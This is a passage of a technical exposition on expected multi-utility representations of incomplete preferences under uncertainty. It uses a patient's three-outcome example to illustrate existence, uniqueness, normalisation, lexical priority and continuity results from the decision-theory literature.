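In the three-outcome example we started from u1 and u2 and worked out the preferences. The theorem lets us go the other way. Suppose we know only that the patient considers M at least as good as L(0.3), and L(0.7) at least as good as M. The corresponding directions are

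d1 = M − L(0.3) = (−0.7, 1, −0.3)

d2 = L(0.7) − M = (0.3, −1, 0.7).

A convex cone contains the sum of any two of its members, and d1 + d2 = (−0.4, 0, 0.4). This is 0.4 times B − W, so B ≽ W. The patient's two answers imply that a full cure is at least as good as no relief, although neither question compared them directly.

A utility function belongs to U if it is non-negative on d1 and d2:

u(M) ≥ 0.7u(W) + 0.3u(B)

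0.3u(W) + 0.7u(B) ≥ u(M).

Together these give u(B) ≥ u(W). If the two are equal, u(M) must equal them as well, and u is constant. Otherwise we can set u(W) = 0 and u(B) = 1, and the inequalities become

0.3 ≤ u(M) ≤ 0.7.

The functions u1 and u2 are the ends of this range. Every function in between is a weighted average of them, so any ranking shared by u1 and u2 is shared by all the others. We have therefore recovered the original pair from two rankings.

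The example also shows how the cone and the utilities produce the same ranking. Any difference between lotteries over W, M and B can be written as a·d1 + b·d2 for some numbers a and b, and the ranking follows from the patient's two answers exactly when neither number is negative. Since u1 is 0 on d1 and 0.4 on d2, while u2 is 0.4 on d1 and 0 on d2, the difference in expected utility is 0.4b under u1 and 0.4a under u2. Neither difference is negative exactly when neither a nor b is, so checking both utilities is the same as checking that the ranking follows from the patient's answers.

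A lottery with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 is at least as good as one with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, because their difference, (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1), equals 0.45·d1 + 0.05·d2, and both coefficients are positive. The difference between M and L(0.5) is 0.5·d1 − 0.5·d2. Reversing the comparison flips both signs, so one coefficient is negative either way, and the patient's answers support neither ranking.

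This last conclusion assumes that the patient has no preferences beyond those that follow from the two answers. Another answer would add a direction to the cone and could remove functions from U. For example, if the patient also considered M at least as good as L(0.4), the lower limit for u(M) would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. If we ask too few questions, U will include utilities that the patient's full preferences would exclude.

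### The algebraic route

Dubra and colleagues credit the cancellation and direction arguments to Shapley and Baucells's *Multiperson Utility* (1998), then an unpublished working paper. Shapley and Baucells used only the algebra of mixing, with no notion of distance or convergence between lotteries, so their results also apply to mixtures that don't involve chance. They described how preorders correspond to convex cones and found conditions under which a set of functions represents a preorder by unanimity. Each of these functions preserves mixtures, meaning that its value at a mixture of two options is the weighted average of its values at those options.

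Dubra and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this as a theory of expected utility. One is that a function can preserve mixtures without being the expectation of any utility. For lotteries over sums of money from 0 to 100, one such function adds up the probabilities of all individual sums that have positive probability. It equals 1 for any sure payment and 0 for a uniform draw from the whole range. If it were an expected utility, every sum would have utility 1, so the uniform draw would also have the value 1. The topological proof avoids such functions by requiring T to be continuous.

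The other obstacle is an assumption that Shapley and Baucells called properness. It requires the cone to have an interior point, meaning a direction from which one can move slightly towards any other direction in the cone's span without leaving the cone. With finitely many outcomes, every cone has an interior point. In the patient's case, B − W is one because it lies strictly between the two edges of the wedge. With infinitely many outcomes, properness can fail, and Dubra and colleagues found it "not at all easy to see" what axiom about preferences would guarantee it.

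McCarthy and colleagues later found an interpretation of properness for preferences. Properness holds exactly when there is a pair x ≽ y such that, for any other ranked pair s ≽ t, some finite multiple of the difference in value between x and y outweighs the difference between s and t. In terms of lotteries, some mixture of x and t must be at least as good as the same mixture of y and s. This answers the complaint that properness has no such meaning, but properness is still a substantial restriction, and the topological proof does not need it.

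Shapley and Baucells set out to study groups. In the published version of their work, *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) allow both individuals and coalitions to have incomplete preferences, and assume that if two disjoint coalitions prefer x to y, so does their union. If every individual and every pair has complete preferences, then under some further conditions every larger coalition does too, and its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For a group of n people, the preferences of n − 1 suitably linked pairs are enough to determine the weights.

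### From the set back to a single utility

The theorem also gives a new proof that an Aumann utility exists, which works for any compact set of outcomes, even an infinite one. The proof adds up the functions in U. U may be uncountable, but on a compact space we can choose a countable list v₁, v₂, v₃, … from U that contains functions arbitrarily close to every function in U.

The list represents the same preferences as U. Suppose some u in U gives p an expected utility δ lower than q's. The list contains a function that differs from u by less than δ/2 at every outcome. Replacing u with this function changes each expected utility by less than δ/2, so p still has the lower expected utility.

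Now let ‖vₙ‖ be the largest absolute value of vₙ, and define

w = the sum over all n of 2⁻ⁿ · vₙ / (1 + ‖vₙ‖).

The nth term is at most 2⁻ⁿ in absolute value, so the sum converges and w is continuous. Since the list represents the preferences and every vₙ has a positive weight, w preserves every indifference and every strict preference.

The weights do not reflect preferences. For the patient, u1 and u2 are enough to represent the preferences. If we list u1 first, it gets twice the weight of u2, and w(M) is about 0.43 on a scale from W = 0 to B = 1, so w ranks L(0.5) above M. If we list u2 first, w(M) is about 0.57, and w ranks M above L(0.5). The patient left this comparison open, but w ranks the two options according to the arbitrary order in which we list the functions.

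The same method works for some sets of outcomes that are not compact. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in the *Supplement to "Caution and Reference Effects"*, consider outcomes that are lists of k real numbers of any size, and assume that more is strictly better. Each lottery is confined to a bounded region, but the utilities can grow without limit, so there may be no largest value to scale them by. They therefore divide the nth function by a number that is at least n! and that also grows with the size of the function on a box that expands with n. The sum then converges on every bounded region.

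Evren notes that the set in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem typically includes some functions that are not Aumann utilities. For example, u1 and u2 each give two options the same expected utility even though one is strictly preferred. Mixing a small amount of w into every function breaks such ties, and letting that amount shrink towards zero preserves the representation. Gorno (2017) proves in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that, under the same axioms, every function in the set can be an Aumann utility. For the patient, we can leave out u1 and u2 and keep the functions strictly between them. The new set represents the same preferences but is no longer closed.

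## How far do the preferences fix the set of utilities?

Dubra and colleagues proved both the expected multi-utility theorem and a uniqueness theorem that identifies all the sets of utilities that represent the same preferences as a given set.

### The uniqueness theorem

We can enlarge a set U of utility functions without changing any ranking by adding constant functions, sums of positive multiples of functions already in the set, and limits. Making all these additions gives ⟨U⟩, the smallest closed convex cone that contains U and the constant functions. By the theorem, two non-empty sets U and V of bounded continuous utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

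For the patient, ⟨U⟩ consists of all functions a·u1 + b·u2 + c, where a and b are not negative and c is any number. One of them is 2·u1 + 3·u2 − 1, which gives W, M and B the values −1, 1.7 and 4. If we rescale it so that W is worth 0 and B is worth 1, M is worth 0.54.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since U represents the same preferences as ⟨U⟩, and V the same as ⟨V⟩. For the other direction, suppose the two cones differ, so that one of them, say ⟨V⟩, contains a function v that is not in ⟨U⟩. The existence proof used a hyperplane to separate a change in probabilities from a cone of changes, and obtained a utility function. Here we separate a utility function from a cone of utility functions, and obtain a change in probabilities. With finitely many outcomes, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a list of numbers μ, one for each outcome, such that

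Σ v(x)μ(x) > 0, but Σ u(x)μ(x) ≤ 0 for every u in ⟨U⟩.

Because ⟨U⟩ contains the constants 1 and −1, the entries of μ must add up to zero. The positive and negative entries therefore have the same total size, and dividing their sizes by that total gives two lotteries, p and q. Every function in U gives q at least as high an expected utility as p, so q ≽ p holds under U. But v gives p a higher expected utility, so q ≽ p fails under V, and the two sets represent different preferences.

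For example, the function v = (0, 0.2, 1) is not in the patient's cone. The list μ = (0.75, −1, 0.25) separates v from the cone, because the sum is 0.05 for v, −0.05 for u1 and −0.45 for u2. This μ is L(0.25) − M. Both u1 and u2 rank M above L(0.25), but v ranks L(0.25) above M. Adding v to the set would therefore leave M and L(0.25) unranked, although the patient strictly prefers M.

Unlike the existence theorem, the uniqueness theorem does not require the outcomes to form a compact space. Leonetti proves a version for countably many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues prove one for mixtures in general. They also describe the cone more simply, as the set of all functions that respect every weak preference, which makes it the largest representation.

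The largest set of utilities that represents a preference depends on which functions we admit, as well as on the preference itself. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 2, … dollars, each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, and the preference is first-order stochastic dominance. The utility function u(n) = n, where n is the number of dollars, respects this preference, so it belongs to the largest set if we admit unbounded utilities but not if we require utilities to be bounded.

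### A single utility as a special case

If U contains a single non-constant function u, then ⟨U⟩ consists of the functions a·u + c with a ≥ 0. Another function v generates the same cone exactly when v = a·u + c with a > 0. This is the familiar uniqueness result for complete preferences, in which only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

The set {u, 2u, 7u − 3} generates the same cone as {u}, so a set with several members can represent a complete preference. The preference is complete exactly when one function would have been enough to represent it.

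If we ignore constants, the cone of a complete preference is a single ray, as *Coalition preferences with independent prospects* puts it. The patient's cone is a wedge between the ray through u1 and the ray through u2. Each ray in the wedge corresponds to one value of M between 0.3 and 0.7, on the scale where W is 0 and B is 1. The preferences determine the wedge, but we can list any functions in it that together generate the whole wedge.

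### What the preferences leave open

Consider three sets of utilities for the patient:

- {u1, u2}, with u1 = (0, 0.3, 1) and u2 = (0, 0.7, 1);
- all functions (0, m, 1) with 0.3 ≤ m ≤ 0.7;
- {u1, 100·u2}, where 100·u2 = (0, 70, 100).

All three sets generate the same wedge, so they represent the same preferences. For instance, M and L(0.6) are incomparable under each set. In the third set, u1 gives M and L(0.6) the values 0.3 and 0.6, while 100·u2 gives them 70 and 60, so the two functions rank them in opposite orders.

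The patient's preferences therefore don't determine whether there are two utilities or infinitely many, whether the average of u1 and u2 is in the set, or whether a unit of utility under u1 equals a unit under u2. They also don't give the functions weights. Under the unanimity formula, if one function ranks two options opposite to the others, the options are left unranked, whatever weight we might want to attach to that function.

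These differences could matter if we gave the set a psychological meaning. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats its members as utility functions that a person finds plausible as descriptions of their own preferences. One patient might find only 0.3 and 0.7 plausible as values of M, and another might also find everything in between plausible, but both would rank every pair of lotteries the same way. The 2004 theorem supplies a convex set because we can always add the averages without changing the ranking, so it isn't evidence that people entertain those averages.

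The preferences do fix the range of each outcome's relative position. For any non-constant u in the patient's cone, the ratio

(u(M) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))

is unaffected when we rescale u or add a constant. Its lowest and highest values are 0.3 and 0.7 in all three sets. The smallest number of utilities that can represent the preferences is fixed too, at two.

### Averages and worst cases

Averaging u1 and u2 does not settle the comparison between M and L(0.6), because the result depends on how each utility is scaled. The plain average is (0, 0.5, 1), which gives M the value 0.5 and L(0.6) the value 0.6, so the lottery ranks above M. Replacing u2 with 100·u2 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the average becomes (0, 35.15, 50.5). If we rescale this so that B is worth 1, M is worth about 0.696 and the lottery is still worth 0.6, so M now ranks above the lottery.

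If we multiply u2 by k before averaging, the rescaled value of M is (0.3 + 0.7k)/(1 + k), which exceeds 0.6 when k is greater than 3. By choosing k, we can give M any value strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, so we can make the average favour either side of any comparison that the patient left open.

Ranking options by their lowest utility has a similar problem. Under {u1, u2}, the lowest value is 0.3 for M and 0.6 for L(0.6), so the lottery ranks higher. Under {10·u1, u2}, the lowest value is 0.7 for M and 0.6 for the lottery, so M ranks higher. Adding a constant to one utility can also reverse this ranking, though it cannot reverse a ranking by averages. For example, adding 1 to u1 gives M the values 1.3 and 0.7 and the lottery the values 1.6 and 0.6, so M again ranks higher.

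Any rule that adds, averages or takes the worst of raw values thus uses information that is not in the preferences. Further preferences are one possible source of it. Suppose the patient settles on a complete ranking that keeps all the earlier rankings and makes M exactly as good as L(0.6). Its utility function is 0.25·u1 + 0.75·u2, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. But if we had written the second function as 100·u2, the same ranking would have given the ratio 1 to 0.03. A weight has no meaning until we fix the scales of the functions. In the group setting of Shapley and Baucells, the weights also come from further preferences, those of pairs of people.

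Weights are even harder to pin down when the members of a group have incomplete preferences. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, under which a society that respects unanimous preferences maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If a member's preferences are incomplete, society must also pick a utility function from that member's set, and different picks can go with different weights. Suppose one member has the patient's preferences, another has complete preferences that value M at 0.4, and society values M at 0.5. Society could be giving both members equal weight and using 0.6 as the first member's value for M, or giving the first member two-thirds of the weight and using 0.55.

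Some rules avoid comparing raw utility values. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) values a lottery over money by finding, for each utility function, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery, and then taking the lowest of these sums. For a coin toss between 0 and 100, the sure sum is 50 if utility equals money and 25 if it equals the square root of money. Multiplying the square root by 100 leaves the sure sum at 25. The three-outcome example has no such range of sure outcomes, so the patient would need some other common measure.

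### Fixing two reference lotteries

A common way to remove the arbitrary scales is to choose two lotteries, one strictly better than the other, and rescale every function so that the better one is worth 1 and the worse one 0. We have been doing this with B and W in the patient's case. If every function in a set has these two values, the only sums of multiples of the functions that keep them are weighted averages. By the uniqueness theorem, the set is then unique up to its closed convex hull, which we get by adding all weighted averages and limits.

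Evren proves this for preferences in which one lottery is strictly better than another exactly when every function gives it a strictly higher expected utility. Each pair of reference lotteries then has a largest and a smallest closed set. The largest is the closed convex hull. The smallest is the closure of the hull's extreme points, which are the functions that are not averages of others in the hull. With B and W as the reference pair, the patient's largest set is the interval of functions from u1 to u2, and the smallest is {u1, u2}.

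Under the unanimity formula, some strictly ranked pairs work less well. M is strictly better than L(0.3), but u1 gives them the same expected utility, so no rescaling of u1 can make M worth 1 and L(0.3) worth 0. The functions that can be rescaled this way become (−3b/7, 1, b), with b ≥ 1.75. Together they still represent the preferences, because M's relative position approaches 0.3 as b grows. But they form a half-line whose only extreme point is the rescaled u2, which does not represent the preferences on its own. This pair therefore has a largest representing set but no smallest one.

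Normalising also makes it easier to compare people. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set the utility of the worst prize to 0 and that of the best to 1, and show that one person is at least as indecisive as another exactly when the closed convex hull of the first person's utilities contains the hull of the second person's. A patient whose values for M run from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore has all of our patient's rankings and some more.

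With the reference pair fixed, the worst value of a lottery is the same for every representing set, since adding averages and limits to a set cannot lower it. The plain average still depends on the set. If we add to u1 and u2 three functions that assign M the values 0.66, 0.67 and 0.68, the preferences stay the same, but the average value of M rises from 0.5 to 0.602, which ranks M above L(0.6).

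The choice of reference pair also matters. The patient strictly prefers B to W, M to W and B to M, and u1 and u2 both assign strictly higher utility to the preferred option in each pair, so any of these pairs could set the scale. The table shows the chance q at which M and L(q) tie under each rule, using only the rescaled versions of u1 and u2. At higher chances, the rule ranks the lottery above M.

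| Reference pair | Tie under the average | Tie under the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0, B = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| W = 0, M = 1 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| M = 0, B = 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Nothing in the theorem favours one row over another. Scaling by the best and worst outcomes, which may seem the natural choice, depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add a serious complication, worse than W, with utility −1 under u1 and −9 under u2. Setting the complication at 0 and B at 1 compresses the differences between the other outcomes far more under u2 than under u1. On the average, M now ties with L(q) at about q = 0.37 instead of 0.50, so L(0.4) now ranks above M, although neither option carries any risk of the complication.

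Some preferences have no best or worst outcome. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) assumes that both exist and argues that this loses no generality, because we can always add two outcomes defined to be better and worse than all the others. That is enough to prove a representation theorem. But the original preferences don't determine how far the added outcomes lie from the rest under each utility function, and those distances set the scale.

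## Where does the theorem fail for infinitely many outcomes or weaker continuity?

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues assumes closed-graph continuity and a compact set of outcomes. A much weaker form of continuity is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not be when there are infinitely many. Whether it is enough in the infinite case often depends on whether lotteries can vary in countably or uncountably many independent directions.

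### Three grades of continuity

Every version of continuity requires that a ranking that holds as lotteries approach a limit also holds at the limit. The versions differ in which lotteries can vary and how they can approach the limit.

- Under mixture continuity, one lottery moves along a straight line. If every mixture of x and y that contains some x is strictly better than z, then y is at least as good as z. This is Aumann's stronger condition.
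- With closed upper and lower sets, one lottery can approach its limit by any route while the other stays fixed. If pₙ ≽ q for every n and pₙ converges to p, then p ≽ q. The same holds with the two sides swapped.
- With a closed graph, as the 2004 theorem requires, both lotteries can move at once.

A closed graph implies closed upper and lower sets, which imply mixture continuity. If preferences satisfy independence and there are finitely many outcomes, all three conditions are equivalent, so mixture continuity is enough for a representation.

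With infinitely many outcomes, the last two conditions also depend on how we define convergence. For Dubra and colleagues, lotteries converge when the expected value of every continuous function converges, so a sure payment of 50 + 1/n converges to a sure payment of 50. McCarthy and colleagues require the value of every mixture-preserving function to converge, including discontinuous ones. The payments then no longer converge to 50, because the probability of receiving exactly 50 is such a function, and it is 0 for every payment in the sequence but 1 for the sure payment of 50. Since fewer sequences of lotteries converge under this stricter definition, continuity rules out fewer preferences.

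### Countable and uncountable dimension

The dimension of a set of lotteries is the number of independent directions in which a lottery can change, which is n − 1 when there are n outcomes. As we saw with Aumann's theorem, mixture continuity and independence guarantee a representation when the dimension is countable. But McCarthy and colleagues also prove that every space of uncountable dimension has a preorder that satisfies both axioms and has no representation by mixture-preserving functions.

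Their counterexample adapts a construction that Victor Klee published in 1953, and Leonetti gives a similar one for lotteries. Suppose there are uncountably many prizes, including a watch, and each comes in a plain and a deluxe version. Upgrading a prize means moving some probability from its plain version to its deluxe version. A person considers it an improvement, for every n, to upgrade the watch together with any n other prizes if each of the others gets an upgrade 1/n² as large as the watch's. The person's only other preferences are those that follow from these.

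With 100 other prizes, each upgrade is 1/10,000 the size of the watch's, and together they add up to 1/100 of it. The total can be as small as we like but never zero, so upgrading the watch alone is not an improvement for this person.

These preferences satisfy mixture continuity. If each lottery has finitely many outcomes, the line between two lotteries involves only finitely many prizes. Every improvement consists of upgrades, which can't cancel one another, so an improvement that involves only those prizes is a combination of basic improvements among them. There are finitely many of these, and finitely many directions always generate a closed cone.

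But no set of expected utilities represents the preferences. Suppose some utility function is consistent with them but falls when we upgrade the watch alone. Rescale it so that the deluxe watch is worth 1 less than the plain one. For any n other prizes, the differences in utility between the deluxe and plain versions must then add up to at least n², since only 1/n² of that total offsets the loss on the watch. There are uncountably many prizes, each with a finite difference, so for some whole number k infinitely many prizes have differences of at most k. Choose n of these, with n greater than k. Their differences add up to at most nk, which is less than n², a contradiction. So every utility function consistent with the preferences assigns the deluxe watch at least as much utility as the plain one, and by the unanimity formula the person would have to favour upgrading the watch alone.

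The argument fails with countably many prizes. If the prizes other than the watch are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and the deluxe version of prize i is worth 2i more than the plain one, then any n of these differences add up to at least n(n+1). This utility function therefore respects all the basic improvements, even though it assigns the deluxe watch a lower value than the plain one.

The differences in this utility function must grow without limit, because the earlier contradiction would return if they all stayed below some k. Leonetti therefore has two theorems for countably many outcomes. The one with bounded utilities requires a stronger form of continuity, under which lotteries converge whenever the expected value of every bounded function converges. The preferences about the watch violate this condition, because the other upgrades together shrink to zero, yet upgrading the watch alone is not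 an improvement.

### Countable domination

McCarthy and colleagues restore the result in uncountable dimension by adding an axiom they call countable domination. It weakens Shapley and Baucells's properness, which requires a single ranked pair to outweigh all the others, by allowing a countable list of pairs. For every ranked pair, the list must contain a pair whose difference outweighs it when multiplied by some finite number.

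The preferences about the watch violate the axiom. Each ranked pair involves finitely many prizes, so any countable list of such pairs leaves some prize out. No multiple of the listed improvements outweighs an improvement that upgrades the missing prize, because the person would never accept a downgrade of one prize for upgrades of others.

However, the axiom can hold in any dimension. Suppose each option consists of a location and a sum of money, and one option is at least as good as another when the extra money it offers is at least the distance between their locations. Even if the locations belong to a space of uncountable dimension, the list needs only one pair, two options at the same location that differ by a dollar, because enough extra dollars make up for any difference in location.

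The proof deals with one missing ranking at a time. If x is not at least as good as y, the difference between x and y and the listed differences together span a space of countable dimension. The earlier result gives a function on that space that respects the preferences there but ranks x below y. A 1937 theorem by Leonid Kantorovich then extends the function to all the options without violating any preference, because multiples of the listed differences outweigh all the others.

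Countable domination is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one infinite sequence of numbers is ranked at least as high as another when it is at least as large in every place. This ranking has a representation, with one utility function for each place. But for any countable list of improvements, we can construct another that grows faster than every multiple of every item on the list, so countable domination fails. McCarthy and colleagues knew of no interesting condition that was both necessary and sufficient.

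### The questions from 2004

Dubra and colleagues did not know whether their 2004 theorem would hold if the closed graph were replaced with closed upper and lower sets, except when the number of outcomes is finite. McCarthy and colleagues rule out the still weaker mixture continuity. It is not enough for the theorem when the compact set of outcomes is infinite, because the set of all lotteries over it then has uncountable dimension. This is true even if the outcomes are countable, since a lottery can spread its probability over infinitely many of them.

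They showed that, in general, the upper and lower sets can be closed when the graph is not, but left the question about these sets open for compact outcome spaces. In their example, each option has two parts, and options are comparable only if their first parts agree. The first part also confines the second to finitely many dimensions. If we hold one option fixed, everything comparable to it lies in a finite-dimensional slice, where rankings are preserved in the limit. If both options vary, they can pass through larger and larger slices, and a ranking can fail in the limit. This preorder has no multi-utility representation.

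Leonetti answered another question from the 2004 paper, about lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. Preferences over these lotteries that satisfy independence and have a closed graph always have a representation if the full set of outcomes is countable, but may not if it is uncountable.

In this result, lotteries converge when the expected value of every utility function converges, and the closed-graph condition applies only to sequences. A convergent sequence of such lotteries can involve only finitely many outcomes altogether, since otherwise some utility function would grow fast enough along the new outcomes to prevent convergence. Given independence, the closed-graph condition therefore requires no more than mixture continuity, so the two negative results are closely related.

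A closed graph in the full topological sense also covers limits that no sequence reaches. McCarthy and colleagues left open whether this stronger condition is always enough, and Leonetti asks the same question for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. He finds one version that works for any number of outcomes. In this version, lotteries converge if, for any choice of positive tolerances, one per outcome, all the probabilities eventually come within their tolerances of the limit. The graph is then closed exactly when a set of utilities, each non-zero at only countably many outcomes, represents the preferences. This is a severe restriction because it excludes someone who ranks lotteries over all sums from 0 to 100 by their average payout. That person's utility is non-zero at uncountably many sums, even after adding a constant.

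### Outcomes without a compact range

The 2004 theorem doesn't cover lotteries whose payouts can be any sum of money, however large. Evren's *On the existence of expected multi-utility representations* (2008) extends it to any metric space that is a union of countably many compact sets, provided each lottery stays within a compact set. The sums from 0 upwards are the union of the ranges from 0 to 1, from 0 to 2, and so on. Each lottery must have a maximum payout, but the maximum can differ between lotteries. If the preorder also meets a boundedness condition, the result extends to all lotteries over the outcomes.

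Dubra and colleagues had hoped to prove the theorem for all lotteries on any complete separable metric space, the usual setting for complete preferences. (A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point.) Their proof fails there because the Krein–Šmulian theorem no longer applies. Ok and Weaver's *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) covers every separable metric space by assuming a stronger form of continuity. The utilities can be unbounded but must be Lipschitz, which means that each changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between two outcomes. This excludes a person whose utility is the square root of money, because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero.

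### Lexical priority

Failures due to uncountable dimension need elaborate preferences, but without mixture continuity the theorem can fail for a simple preference over three outcomes. An example is the person discussed earlier who ranks lotteries by the chance of avoiding W and uses the chance of B only to break ties. This is called lexical priority because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

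We have also seen that the cone of this preference is not closed, because it is a half-plane that includes only half of its edge. The missing half consists of changes that move probability from B to M without affecting W. Any utility function that respects the preference must be non-negative on the whole edge, so it must give M and B the same value. It can therefore express the priority on avoiding W but not the tie-breaker between M and B.

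Giving the tie-breaker a very small weight doesn't solve the problem. The utility function (0, 1, 1.01) ranks B above M, but it also ranks a lottery with a 99.5% chance of B and a 0.5% chance of W above getting M for certain. If we reduce the extra 0.01, the chance of W has to be smaller for the lottery to rank above M, but some positive chance is always small enough.

A vector of utilities can represent this preference. Let W be worth (0, 0), M (1, 0) and B (1, 1). The expected value of a lottery is then its chance of avoiding W followed by its chance of B, and we compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that every complete preference that satisfies independence has such a lexicographic expected utility, although it may need more than two components. The vector is less unique than an ordinary utility. We can rescale each component by a positive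 factor and also add any multiple of an earlier component to a later one, because the later one matters only when the earlier ones are equal.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends Hausner's result to sequential decisions, where outcomes are sequences of events. Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the number of utility components, so the paper focuses on a simple setting that leads to two and derives a recursive equation for the utility of a sequence.

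Incomplete preferences need a set of lexicographic utility vectors. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that a preorder satisfies independence exactly when some set of lexicographic expected utilities represents it by unanimity. They assume neither completeness nor continuity, and the dimension can be uncountable. The proof shows that any such preorder is the intersection of all the complete rankings that extend it and satisfy independence, and that each of those rankings has a lexicographic utility.

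McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give an example with both a gap and a lexical priority. Someone cares about fame, love and money, and weighs fame against love in two ways:

F₁ = (2 × fame + love)/3

F₂ = (fame + 2 × love)/3.

One bundle is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both F₁ and F₂, except that money decides when both scores are equal. A unit of fame and a unit of love are incomparable, but two units of fame are better than one of love, and no amount of money makes up for a loss of fame alone. The vectors (F₁, F₂, money) and (F₂, F₁, money) together represent this preference. The shorter vectors (F₁, money) and (F₂, money) do not, because when two bundles tie on F₁ and the one with the higher F₂ has less money, the person prefers that one but the shorter vectors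 leave the two unranked.

We can also keep real-valued utilities and change the unanimity formula. In the representation of Hara and colleagues, p is weakly preferred to q exactly when every set in a collection contains a function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Leonetti proves that, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, every reflexive relation that satisfies independence has such a representation, even without continuity. For the person who puts avoiding W first, we can use one set for each positive number δ, containing all the functions (0, 1, 1 + t) with t between 0 and δ. If p has a lower chance of W than q, every set contains a function with t small enough to give p the higher expected utility. If p has a higher chance of W, no function in the set does so once δ is small enough. If the chances of W are equal, every function gives a higher expected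 utility to the lottery with the higher chance of B.

### Is continuity a norm?

McCarthy and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper that independence is the essence of expected utility, and that rationality doesn't require continuity. Someone could reasonably think torture with a dollar is slightly better than torture without it, but still prefer any gamble between torture and a comfortable life, however small the chance of comfort, to certain torture with the dollar. Mixture continuity would then imply that torture without the dollar is at least as good as torture with it.

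A defender of continuity can point out that people drive across town to save a few dollars, although driving slightly raises their chance of a violent death. Someone who gave avoiding such a death lexical priority could never do this, and would have to give up any amount of comfort for the smallest reduction in risk. Since two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, other considerations would hardly ever affect their choices. People's willingness to drive is good evidence that most of them don't give avoiding a violent death lexical priority, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is irrational, because a person could accept all these consequences without contradiction.

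Theorists also use lexical priorities. Game theorists have dropped continuity to select among Nash equilibria, and some ethicists use lexical priorities to avoid Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

Incompleteness provides another argument. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, by McCarthy and Mikkola, studies mixture continuity together with the Archimedean axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition that Aumann replaced with a weaker one. For complete preferences that satisfy independence, the two conditions are equivalent. Without completeness, they jointly imply that if x is comparable to y, and y to z, then x is comparable to z. The patient's preferences violate this because M and L(0.5) are both comparable to W but not to each other.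 If there is a worst outcome comparable to every lottery, the two conditions together imply completeness.

The 2017 paper concludes that the intuition behind both conditions may be unreliable. But the patient's preferences violate the Archimedean axiom while satisfying mixture continuity, and the patient gives nothing infinite weight. So anyone who accepts gaps of this kind has a reason to give up the Archimedean axiom but can keep mixture continuity.

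Mixture continuity demands more of some preferences than of others. Suppose another patient prefers M to L(q) for every q below 0.3 but leaves M and L(0.3) unranked. Mixture continuity requires M to be at least as good as L(0.3). This settles only one borderline case, so treating the axiom as a convenience seems harmless here. But for someone with a lexical priority, the same axiom would rule out the tie-breaker.

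Closed-graph continuity, as Dubra and colleagues define it, is harder to defend as a norm. Suppose someone needs 50 to repay a debt and gains nothing from a smaller amount or from any excess. Their utility is 0 below 50 and 1 from 50 upwards. For every n, they are indifferent between sure payments of 10 and 50 − 1/n, but they prefer the limit, a sure payment of 50, to a sure payment of 10. This person has complete preferences and maximises expected utility, yet violates closed-graph continuity because their utility function jumps at 50.

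## Does it matter whether one starts from strict or from weak preference?

The patient who prefers M to L(q) for every q below 0.3 but leaves M and L(0.3) unranked violates mixture continuity. But u1 and u2 describe this patient's preferences too, if we read unanimity differently. The theorems so far define weak preference first: p is at least as good as q when every utility function gives p at least as high an expected utility. We could instead define strict preference first:

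p ≻ q exactly when E_p(u) > E_q(u) for every u in U.

Two lotteries are then indifferent when every function gives them equal expected utilities, and any other unranked pair is incomparable.

The two readings give different results for M and L(0.3), which tie under u1. On the weak reading M is strictly better, because it has higher utility under u2. On the strict reading the two are incomparable, because M would need higher utility under u1 as well. Likewise, L(0.7) is strictly better than M on the weak reading and incomparable to it on the strict reading. The readings agree at every other q, so M and L(q) are incomparable for q between 0.3 and 0.7 on both readings, with the endpoints included only on the strict reading.

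Because of these ties, u1 and u2 are not Aumann utilities on the weak reading, although all the functions strictly between them are. On the strict reading, u1 and u2 are Aumann utilities as well, since both assign a higher value to whichever option the patient strictly prefers.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Each reading has an attractive continuity property. On the weak reading, M is at least as good as L(q) for every q from 0 to 0.3, including 0.3, so the ranking still holds in the limit as q approaches 0.3. On the strict reading, M is strictly better than L(q) only for q below 0.3, so every strict preference still holds after a small enough change in q. A set with this second property is called open, meaning that each member can change slightly in any available direction without leaving the set.

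The preferences of a patient with a gap cannot combine a closed weak preference with an open strict preference. Such a patient is never indifferent between M and any L(q), so M is at least as good as L(q) at exactly the values of q where it is strictly better. If both properties held, this set of values would be both closed and open in [0, 1], so it would have to be empty or the whole interval. But it contains 0, because M is better than W, and doesn't contain 1, because B is better than M.

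Schmeidler (1971) proved this in general in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*. A preorder with at least one strict preference on a connected set is complete if, for every option, the options at least as good and the options at most as good each form a closed set, and the strictly better and the strictly worse options each form an open set. A set is connected if its only subsets that are both open and closed are itself and the empty set. The set of lotteries is connected because a line of mixtures joins any two of them.

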